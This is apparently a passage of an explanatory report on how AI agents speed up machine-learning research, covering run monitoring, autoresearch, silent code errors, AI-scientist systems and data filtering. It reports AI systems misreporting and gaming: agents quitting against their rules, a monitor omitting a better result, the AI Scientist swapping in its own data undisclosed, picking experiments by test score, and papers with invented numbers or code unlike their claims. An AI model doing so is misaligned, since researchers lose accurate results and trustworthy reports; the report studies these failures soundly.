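| A GPU breaks | Exclude the machine and restart from the last checkpoint | If the same run fails three times |
| A run needs too much memory | Process each batch in smaller pieces | If only a smaller model would fit |
| A run makes no progress for 20 minutes | Save the logs and restart it | If several runs hang at once |
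| The loss keeps rising | Save the logs and a checkpoint | Before changing the learning rate or data |
| The sweep reaches its budget | Stop launching runs | Before spending more |

These rules let the agent change how a run executes but not what the experiment compares. If the agent lowered the learning rate to try to save a failing run, for example, the researcher would have three runs at the intended rate instead of four, and she might never learn that the original rate was too high.

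*Interactive Training* (2025) presents a system that lets people or agents change settings while a model trains. It warns that agents may have seen too few examples of such interventions to intervene reliably. Two operators may also intervene differently and end up with different models, so the system logs each change for others to replay.

### Repairing crashes

Agents are well suited to repairing crashes because a crash usually leaves an error message, and rerunning the job tests the repair. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two agents designed experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos for 27 days. When a run failed, the system passed the error to a language model, which proposed a code change. Of 64 attempted repairs, 52 (81%) worked the first time. That is a good rate, but Li doesn't report how long a person would have taken to make the same repairs,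 and a repaired run can still give a wrong result.

The best-known example of time saved comes from Anthropic, where an upgrade was crashing training jobs and had affected tens of thousands of them. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little written context. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found that a single obscure debugging flag was triggering the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

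If those are eight-hour days, Claude finished 8 to 12 times faster than a person would have. The speedup could be larger when measured by the engineer's own time, because the engineer may have spent only a few minutes of the two hours on the problem. But this is an anecdote that Anthropic chose to illustrate a success. Nobody timed a second engineer on the same problem, and failed investigations would be less likely to appear in a company's report.

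OpenAI has broader but less direct evidence. Researchers there now post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Several teams that held office hours to help with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026. One stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Staff also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

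This pattern is what we would expect if agents were answering the questions, which would save time for both the people who asked and the people who used to answer. However, these are correlations, and better documentation or more stable infrastructure could also reduce the number of questions. Researchers might also spend longer on a problem with an agent than they would have spent asking a colleague. OpenAI's agents also do more monitoring than they did in January, but this doesn't show how many human hours they save.

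### Karpathy's autoresearch

An agent can also use the result of each run to decide what to try next. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent does this while training a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on unseen text. It keeps the change if the error falls and otherwise goes back to the previous version. One GPU can run about 12 such experiments an hour, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

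Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. This cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The improvements therefore held on a somewhat larger model, though one still very small by commercial standards.

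Many of the improvements were changes to settings. Garry's List describes a session in which 15 of 83 experiments led to improvements, and the agent's changes included halving the batch size and adjusting several learning rates. The agent could not change the code that prepared the data, so it could not make the kind of change behind the largest gain on the *nanochat* leaderboard before autoresearch, a switch to another dataset that cut training from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That switch saved more than three times as much time as the agent's 20 improvements together.

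Karpathy, whose training program had only 630 lines of code, accepts that the process is much more complex for the largest models but expects every leading AI company to use it. METR (2026) cautions that, for any result of this kind, a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Some improvements do carry over. The optimizer Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, came from a public contest to train a small model quickly, and the developers of the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it. But people invented Muon, and METR rates the four agent-assisted records in that contest as shallow or moderate contributions. Most recent human records are similar, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas.

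### Agents against ordinary search programs

Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better models and settings. He replied that one such method was far weaker than an agent that can write any code and learn from previous experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested his claim on the autoresearch task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.

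Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training on one GPU and repeated the test three times. The ordinary search programs could change 14 hyperparameters within fixed ranges. One, TPE, estimates which values tend to give good or bad results and uses those estimates to choose the values for the next run. Another, CMA-ES, keeps a best guess and a range around it, and updates both after each batch of results. Agents either worked with the same 14 hyperparameters or edited the code freely.

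The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from about 0.991.

| Method | Best score (mean) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent limited to 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
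| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

The strongest agent, which used Opus, is better described as tied with TPE, the best ordinary program, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it fell short. The two differed by only 0.0002, while each method's results varied by about ten times as much between repeats. The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random choice because it hardly moved from its starting point, but it used a much weaker model than Opus.

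The best method combined a language model with a search program, CMA-ES. In about 30% of runs, the language model received CMA-ES's current state and could replace its suggestion. In one successful run with a smaller model, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and the model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. The model also chose an attention pattern that uses less memory. But when the 27B model controlled 80% of the runs, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

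For a sweep over a few known settings, an ordinary search program is probably the better choice, and an agent can set it up. The comparison slightly favours the agents, because the 24 hours exclude the time spent running the language models. But someone had to choose sensible ranges for the search programs, while the agent editing code didn't need them. The agents also had no access to papers or documentation. This was one small task, and stronger models have come out since, so the tie may not last.

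Agents have a clearer advantage when the useful options are hard to list in advance. In Li's dashcam experiments, the choice of model design explained 94% of the variation in results. After 50 runs, the agents had reached a score of 0.985 (higher is better), compared with 0.965 for designs chosen at random. When Li drew 50 designs at random from those the agents had proposed, the score reached 0.988. The agents therefore helped by proposing good designs, not by choosing a good order in which to try them. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best of the whole campaign, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence. Fixing four infrastructure bugs also produced some of the largest jumps during the campaign.

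### Two weeks with little supervision

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes in more detail how such loops go wrong. The company, which builds tools for automated research, let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex search for about two weeks for an optimizer that would train a small model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

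The 2% improvement took about 14,000 GPU-hours. The company used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle, but at $3 an hour that time would have cost $42,000. The agents were good at sweeps and at combining known methods, many of which came from recent public submissions by people. When the company required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, and sometimes because an agent had broken a rule or spent too long on one method. In its first session, Claude Code repeatedly decided that it had finished and spent about 22 hours in total waiting for instructions, although its written rules required it to continue. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it ended some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which could make a method that does best late in training look like a failure.

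The company eventually gave the routine checks to a monitoring agent, which also made mistakes. It reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when the logs contained a run at 2,949. Nobody had told the agent to leave out results that Codex had not formally saved, but it did. A researcher who relied on this summary might have stopped the more promising of two searches.

### Machine time and expensive mistakes

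Agents cut the researcher's time on a sweep much more than the sweep's total time. Suppose a researcher has 20 six-hour runs and a cluster that can run four at once. If setting up, watching and repairing the runs takes her 150 minutes by hand and 30 minutes with an agent (both figures are invented), her work goes five times faster. The sweep still takes at least 30 hours, though an agent can avoid some delays beyond that, such as when a run crashes at 1 a.m. and nobody restarts it until 9 a.m.

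Compute also limits how many experiments people can run. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This coincided with wider use of Codex, but also with much more computing power. If a group doubles its GPUs and its experiments stay the same size, it can run twice as many without agents doing anything new. A better measure of the agents' effect would be the human time spent on each experiment of a given size.

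Experiments still require paid computing time, even if the labour is free. The 20 improvements from autoresearch save 0.22 hours per training run on a machine with eight GPUs, which is about $5 at *nanochat*'s price of $24 an hour. If each of the 700 experiments used one GPU for five minutes, the search cost about $175, so it would pay for itself after about 33 training runs. This leaves out the cost of the agent's tokens.

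For a large model, 700 full-size attempts would take far too much compute. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) points out that earlier automated methods for configuring experiments assume that trial and error takes little compute. It instead trains agents on many low-compute experiments so that they can choose good settings for high-compute ones. This could reduce the number of large runs, provided that the lessons from small models still apply to large ones.

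Mistakes also cost more on large runs. At $3 per GPU-hour, stopping a five-minute run on one GPU by mistake wastes at most 25 cents. If an agent watching a run on 1,000 GPUs mistakes a brief spike in the loss for divergence and goes back to a checkpoint from 12 hours earlier, it discards 12,000 GPU-hours, worth $36,000. Waking an engineer to look at the curve might have taken ten minutes.

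## Code that runs but gives wrong results

A silent error, unlike a crashed training run, doesn't alert the researcher that something needs fixing. Agents now write a lot of research code that nobody reads closely, so the time they save depends partly on how often their code contains such errors and on how much work people build on a wrong result before someone notices.

### Why training hides mistakes

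A neural network can usually find some pattern even in badly prepared data, so the loss often falls when the code is wrong.

| Mistake | Effect on the model | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are one position off, so a language model has to predict the token after next | It learns a harder task than intended | A loss that falls steadily but levels off too high |
| The attention mask is missing, so the model has access to later tokens | It copies the next token instead of predicting it | A very low loss |
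| The training data contain some of the test problems | It memorises their answers | A high test score |
| The score is an average over batches of different sizes | None | A score that is too high or too low |

In the last case, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right in one batch and all 10 right in a smaller final batch. The average of the two accuracies is 80%, but the model got only 70 of 110 answers right, or 64%.

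The first mistake lowers the score and could lead a researcher to abandon a good idea, while the others can raise it. People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so errors that raise the score probably go unnoticed longer.

### Normalising before splitting

Many programs normalise their data, which means putting the numbers on a common scale, often by subtracting the mean. The program should split the data into training and test sets first and calculate the mean from the training set alone. If it normalises before splitting, information about the test set leaks into training.

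In an invented example, a researcher wants to predict how long training jobs take. Four past jobs took 10, 12, 14 and 20 minutes, and she holds out the 20-minute job for testing. Her model has learned nothing useful and always predicts zero, which represents the mean because the times are normalised.

| Order of steps | Mean | Prediction for the test job | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, then normalise | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
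| Normalise, then split | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |

The reported error falls by a quarter, although the model is equally useless in both cases. The mean included the test job's actual time, 20 minutes, which moved the prediction closer to 20. This couldn't happen with a new job, because its time isn't known yet.

With thousands of examples, the test values hardly move the mean, so this leak often does little harm. A leak can do much more harm when the step before the split uses the labels. Suppose coin flips decide the labels of 20 examples and the values of 1,000 yes-or-no features. No feature can predict the labels, so the true accuracy is 50%. But if the researcher picks the feature that best matches all 20 labels, it will typically match about 17 of them by luck. When she tests it on ten of the same examples, it will score about 85%. If she had chosen the feature using only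 the other ten examples, it would have matched about half of the test labels.

### Two AI scientist systems under test

Some systems now carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist (from Sakana AI), for four methodological errors. The AI Scientist used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to write its code.

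Luo and colleagues invented a task that the models could not have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They designed a separate test to detect each error.

Each system had to pick four benchmark datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. When the AI Scientist was given the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest datasets made up 47% of its choices, up from 18% without those scores.

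Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI research systems, the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, would train on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. In five of its runs, the AI Scientist had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and the papers the systems wrote often didn't mention it.

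**Choice of metric.** The systems could report either of two equally valid scores, and the flipped labels had lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs, using measures such as the training loss instead.

The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and choose the most promising. To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues gave them five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist picked that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

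Selecting experiments by their test scores inflates the final result, just as picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 random features does. The AI Scientist did this partly because its design showed the model the test scores. A stronger model might ignore them, but hiding them until the end would be more reliable. The other errors depend more on the model, so they may be less common with the agents of late 2026.

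### When the paper and the code disagree

Another way to find silent errors is to compare a paper's claims with what its code did. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, on 12 ideas for making recommendation software use less energy. Five experiments failed because of coding errors the system could not fix. The other seven produced papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

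One of those seven experiments was meant to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but the code kept it at 2 throughout. The system also did not rerun the older method it was comparing against. The new method then appeared more accurate, although its design could only save energy, not improve accuracy. Nothing crashed. The system's own reviewing tool recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious flaws.

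Three studies from 2026 cover newer systems:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three general coding agents write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science, eight of them mostly machine learning. Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its code and results.
- Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, report on an automated system that wrote 166 papers on machine learning. Volunteer reviewers checked 140 of them, with access to the code, logs and raw output.
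- Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, compared their own system at Google with four others on five problems in computer systems. Language models judged whether each paper described a fundamentally different method from the one in the code.

| Study | What wrote the papers | Papers checked | Papers with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 7 | 57% had wrong or invented numbers |
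| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 39 | 5% did not match their code or results |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 39 | 31% did not match |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Kimi Code, K2.5 | 39 | 77% did not match |
| Tang and colleagues | FARS | 140 | 28% had an integrity problem of any kind, including false citations |
| Meng and colleagues | Four rival systems | 15 each | 20% to 80%, depending on the system, described a different method |
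| Meng and colleagues | ScientistOne | 15 | 7% described a different method |

The three agents in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues all used models from about the same time, so progress between model generations can't fully explain the range from 5% to 77%. The agents also wrote different kinds of papers. Codex mostly ran small empirical studies, while 79% of Kimi Code's papers proposed a new method. Proposing a method adds claims that the code can fail to support. Codex's low rate is therefore partly due to the modest scope of its papers, 41% of which had too few experiments to support much of a conclusion.

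Some mismatches arise because the agent misreported the results of an experiment that ran correctly. In others, the code did something much simpler than the paper claims. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper by the second AI Scientist that claimed to use two standard particle-physics simulators, but the code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

These checks also miss errors that the paper describes accurately. If a program normalises the data before splitting it and the paper reports this, the code and the paper match. Testing the finding itself is stricter. Tang and colleagues cite CodeScientist, a 2025 system that ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 candidate discoveries. Only six passed further validation.

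### How often people make these mistakes

Code written by human researchers can also differ from what their papers describe. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 confirmed mismatches, nearly all from AI research. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's output by learned amounts, but the code first maps both amounts into the range from 0 to 1. About half of the mismatches involve the algorithm or the loss.

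Of the 92 cases, 50 came from 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. These cases affected at most 29% of the papers, since some papers may have had more than one. The other 42 came from problems that users had reported on GitHub across 1,890 research projects, or about two cases per 100 projects. The difference is probably due more to how hard people looked than to the quality of the code.

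Neither figure is a true human error rate. A reproduction can miss mismatches, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, whereas the studies of AI papers counted wrong numbers as well. Judging by these figures, Kimi Code's 77% is probably worse than typical human work, but Claude Code's 31% may not be, and there is no good basis for calling Codex's 5% better. A fair comparison would have the same people check human and AI papers on the same topics without knowing which was which.

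### Tests with a known answer

A researcher can catch some silent errors by running her code on a problem where she knows the result. An untrained model choosing among ten classes should give them roughly equal probability, so its loss should start near ln 10, or about 2.3. If the loss starts at 0.4, the model may have access to the answers.

Another test is to shuffle the labels before running the whole program. No method can predict random labels, so the test accuracy should be near chance. The program that chooses one of 1,000 features before splitting the data would still score about 85%, exposing the leak. Luo and colleagues similarly flipped test labels to set a limit that no legitimate result should exceed.

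Software can automate some of this. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduced TheDeepChecker, which tests whether a training program has the properties a healthy one should have. It checks the data, starting weights and initial loss, then whether the model can fit a single batch, and finally how training proceeds. *torchtest2* (2026) provides similar checks for PyTorch that run before training begins.

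TrainCheck, a tool from 2025, records what happens inside training programs that are known to work and automatically looks for invariants, which are conditions that always hold. One might be that copies of the same weights on different GPUs stay identical. It then checks new runs against these invariants. According to *torchtest2*, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration.

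That is an excellent result, since an iteration often takes seconds and the error might otherwise spoil weeks of training. But most of the 20 errors were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. A researcher's own mistake may not break any invariant. For instance, training on leaked data can look normal at every step.

Known-answer tests can also be wrong. SciCode is a set of scientific programming problems with numerical tests written by scientists. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that an expert review of SciCode found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that they rejected correct code. An agent that changes correct code to pass such a test may make it give wrong results.

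### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review code for errors that no simple test covers. It needs access to the code, because a well-written paper can hide a flawed experiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used AI reviewers to score papers written by three AI agents, including Claude Code. A reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as typical human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). Scores for all three agents fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs.

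Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the code and logs helps. For each of their four errors, they assembled 200 projects, half of them containing the error, and added errors by hand where the systems had made too few. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect whether each project contained the error. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the code and logs as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later version of the study, in which the figures are 54% and 82%.

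Even with the code and logs, the Gemini model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, while it caught 78% of the flawed ones. If only 10 of 100 projects contained the error, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 sound ones, so a researcher would have to investigate about 35 warnings to find 8 errors.

Newer models still miss many mismatches between papers and code. The best of the 22 models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models had particular trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. *Dude* (2026) proposes a team of agents that searches both from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper.

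Finding about half of the mismatches can still be useful, because human reviewers often don't open the code. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding inconsistencies in the code, and one wrote that checking code was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than people.

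Anthropic reports a similar detection rate for its own software. A Claude model now reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had written that code and missed those bugs.

However, these were product incidents, not research errors. A bug that causes an incident has visible effects, such as an outage, while a silent error in an experiment may never be noticed. The same reviewer could catch more or less than a third of research errors. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

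### How rare errors cancel a large saving

Beel and colleagues estimate that the first AI Scientist worked 3 to 11 times faster than a person. They spent 25 hours on the seven papers, not counting installation, or about 3.5 hours each. An experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours for a paper of similar quality. But at most three of the seven papers had correct numbers, so each correct paper took at least 8.3 hours of human work. On that basis, the speedup over an experienced researcher is only 1.2x to 2.4x, assuming the researcher makes no such errors and someone already knows which papers to discard.

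To include undetected errors in the net-time formula, multiply the chance of one by the time it later wastes, and add the result to both the time by hand and the time with AI:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{hand}} + e_{\text{hand}}\,L}{T_{\text{AI}} + e_{\text{AI}}\,L}$$

Here $T$ is the human time for the task, $e$ is the chance of a silent error, meaning one that nobody catches at first, and $L$ is the time such an error wastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluation script takes a researcher four hours by hand and one hour with an agent. A silent error in the script wastes two working weeks, or 80 hours, and she makes one in 2% of the scripts she writes herself. Her expected total time by hand is 4 + 0.02 × 80 = 5.6 hours.

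| Agent's rate of undetected errors | Real cost with the agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 hour | 5.6x |
| 1% | 1.8 hours | 3.1x |
| 2% | 2.6 hours | 2.2x |
| 5% | 5.0 hours | 1.1x |
| 10% | 9.0 hours | 0.6x |

The speedup appears to be 4x if errors are ignored. It falls to 2.2x even if the agent is as reliable as the researcher, because the agent writes the script faster but doesn't shorten the two weeks lost to an error. If the agent's error rate is above 5.75%, the researcher would do better to write the script herself.

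Extra checking is often worth the time in such a case. If 30 more minutes of tests and review catch half of the errors at the 5% rate, the average total time, including time lost to errors, falls from 5 hours to 3.5, and the speedup rises from 1.1x to 1.6x. The extra half hour saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the error rate by just over 0.6 percentage points.

Small error rates also add up over a project. If an experiment depends on 20 pieces of code and each has an independent 1% chance of a silent error, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Some of those errors won't affect the conclusion, but the researcher can't know which without finding them.

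The time lost to an error varies much more between tasks than the time it takes to write the code. If the four-hour script only draws plots for an internal meeting and a mistake would waste one hour, the agent could make errors 10% of the time and still give a speedup of about 3.7x.

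## Building, cleaning and filtering datasets

The silent error in the invented arithmetic project came from a data filter that removed the hardest problems from the test set. An AI agent can write the code that collects, cleans and filters the data, or a language model can read the documents itself and decide which ones to keep. Having a model read the documents replaces much more human work, because a modern training set contains far more text than any group of people could read.

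### How FineWeb-Edu filtered the web

The best-known example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text from which simple rules had already removed a lot of duplicates and gibberish. They then selected its educational pages:

1. **Score a sample.** Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, gave 460,000 random pages a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on school-level knowledge, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.
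2. **Train a small classifier.** A much smaller model learned to predict the scores from 410,000 of these pages. The other 50,000 served as a test.
3. **Choose a threshold.** The team compared several and settled on a minimum score of 3.
4. **Filter everything.** The classifier scored all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours and kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the text.

The small classifier makes this affordable. At $3 per GPU-hour, the last step would cost about $18,000. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling just the pages in FineWeb-Edu with a large model, Gemini Flash, would cost about $46 million. FineWeb is more than 11 times as large, so labeling it the same way would cost over $500 million.

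To test the result, Penedo and colleagues trained two small models on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. These gains are large for a change in data alone, but both tests resemble the material the filter selects.

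### Labelling the sample by hand

At one minute per page, a person would need about 7,700 hours, or a little over four years of full-time work, to read and score all 460,000 pages. Having three people score each page would make the labels more reliable but raise the total to more than 12 years of work.

If the researchers spent 80 hours (an invented figure) writing the prompt and checking its scores, the labelling would go about 96 times faster than with four years of reading. But few groups would have paid for that much reading. Earlier datasets mostly relied on rules, such as dropping lines that don't end in punctuation. The 96x is therefore a speedup on a new task.

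Groups still use both FineWeb-Edu and the method behind it. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes the dataset in the training data for a new model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the method to German, using a newer Llama model to score 500,000 documents for coherence and information value as well as educational quality.

### Rewriting pages

A language model can also rewrite a page before another model trains on it. *BeyondWeb* (2025) argues that rewriting covers more subjects and costs less than generating text from scratch, which depends on the knowledge and quirks of a large model.

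Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to compare methods of rewriting web text. For each method, they trained a small model on half rewritten and half original web text, then averaged its scores on 12 tests. The table compares some of the results with the result for DCLM, the best dataset of ordinary web text they tried.

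| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Pages rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Pages rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |

Niklaus and colleagues found that the format of rewritten training text mattered more than the size of the model that rewrote it. A model with 1 billion parameters produced better maths problems for training than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). Using small models for rewriting helped them cut the cost of generating data by up to 30 times compared with earlier methods. In most of their tests, they trained models with only 1.2 billion parameters, but the pattern was similar for models of up to 6.2 billion.

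Companies now do this at a large scale. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a training set that the company built with Arcee AI for Arcee's Trinity models. The set combines more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion tokens of selected web text.

### Style, dialect and leaked tests

A classifier trained on a language model's scores also learns the model's biases. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% for their classifier. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages both lower an F1 score. But they treated Llama's scores as the correct answers, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama and could be high even if people disagreed with both Llama and the classifier.

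Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. This raised the pages' average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, about 5% to 7% of pages rose above the threshold, which is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of its text.

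Some of the problem comes from the original labels. Students who scored 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages. Other classifiers learn different shortcuts, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that seemed to treat short texts as better.

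Filters can also remove most of the text in a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training sets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. They found it in 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about 33 times less. The exact shares are unreliable because the automatic detector also picked up texts such as lists of rappers' names. However, most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

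Filtering can also make some subjects rarer. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a smaller share of pages about business, law, entertainment and travel than FineWeb. This may not matter for a model that tutors maths, but it could for one that answers questions about rental contracts.

A quality filter can also make leaked test questions more common. If a page of test questions survives a filter that keeps 5% of documents, its share of the dataset becomes 20 times larger. *Gaperon* (2025) found that the DCLM classifier ranks such pages highly enough for them to survive, and that the classifiers that improve training most also tend to rank test questions highest. A researcher could then mistake gains from memorised answers for gains from better data.

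Leaked answers probably don't explain much of FineWeb-Edu's gain on MMLU, though. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked several datasets for text from 12 tests. MMLU was one of the three tests that overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were in background passages and didn't reveal the answers. The usual remedy for leaks is to remove any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test. This works less well on rewritten data, which can contain the same question in different words.

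### Agents that build data pipelines

Agents have become much better at working with messy files. KramaBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 104 tasks in six domains, according to *Fail Loudly* (2026). An agent has to find the right files among many, clean and combine them, and calculate an answer. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists top scores of 22% for the benchmark's own agents and 50% for other systems. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 82% and GPT-6 Astra 81%.

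The most common remaining mistake across the five benchmarks was selecting the wrong part of the data, such as the wrong rows or the wrong year. Giving the strongest models a summary of what each file contains made them look at the data less, even though the summary was rarely wrong. In the runs where they stopped looking, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Researchers who document their files for an agent should still check that the agent opened them.

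ELT-Bench, also from 2025, separates two parts of the work. An agent first copies data from several sources into one database, then transforms it into the requested tables. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same agent software and a newer model.

| Part of the work | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected benchmark |
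|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 37% | 96% | – |
| Transforming it | 1% | 23% | 33% |

Copying data has a definite goal, which is to transfer every source table, while transforming it requires the agent to work out what a column called "active customers" should count. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so current models probably do better than 33%.

The corrections came from a second agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which investigated 660 columns that didn't match the expected answers. For 630 of them, it wrote a query that reproduced the expected values exactly, which made it easier to see where the two versions differed. No reasonable query worked for the other 30, which suggested that the expected values were wrong. The agent did the slow investigation, and its queries gave a data engineer something concrete to check. The engineer read every report and found no diagnosis that needed correcting.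 About a third of the mismatches turned out to be caused by errors in the benchmark.

A data pipeline that works once can still fail later. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had 11 models write pipelines that process data in batches. Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed an ordinary test. Kothari then delivered the same data late, twice or out of order, or crashed the pipeline halfway. Among pipelines that had passed, the share that silently gave wrong results ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79% for Codestral.

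Most models had more trouble with repeated data than with data in the wrong order. For the researcher studying near-duplicates, a pipeline that adds the same documents again after a crash would bring back the duplication she wanted to remove. Warning one model cut its silent failures from 48% to 11%, but its crashes rose from 9% to 37%. This is still an improvement, because crashes are easier to notice. Four engineers given five of the same tasks also made mistakes, mainly with data in the wrong order, but the comparison is too small to show whether people or agents are more reliable.

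### Letting agents choose the data

An agent can also choose which examples to train on, using the trained model's scores to improve its next selection. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts per session. Random selection gave an average score of 31.9, the best published method 33.3 and Claude Code 33.7. Training on all the examples gave 37.1.

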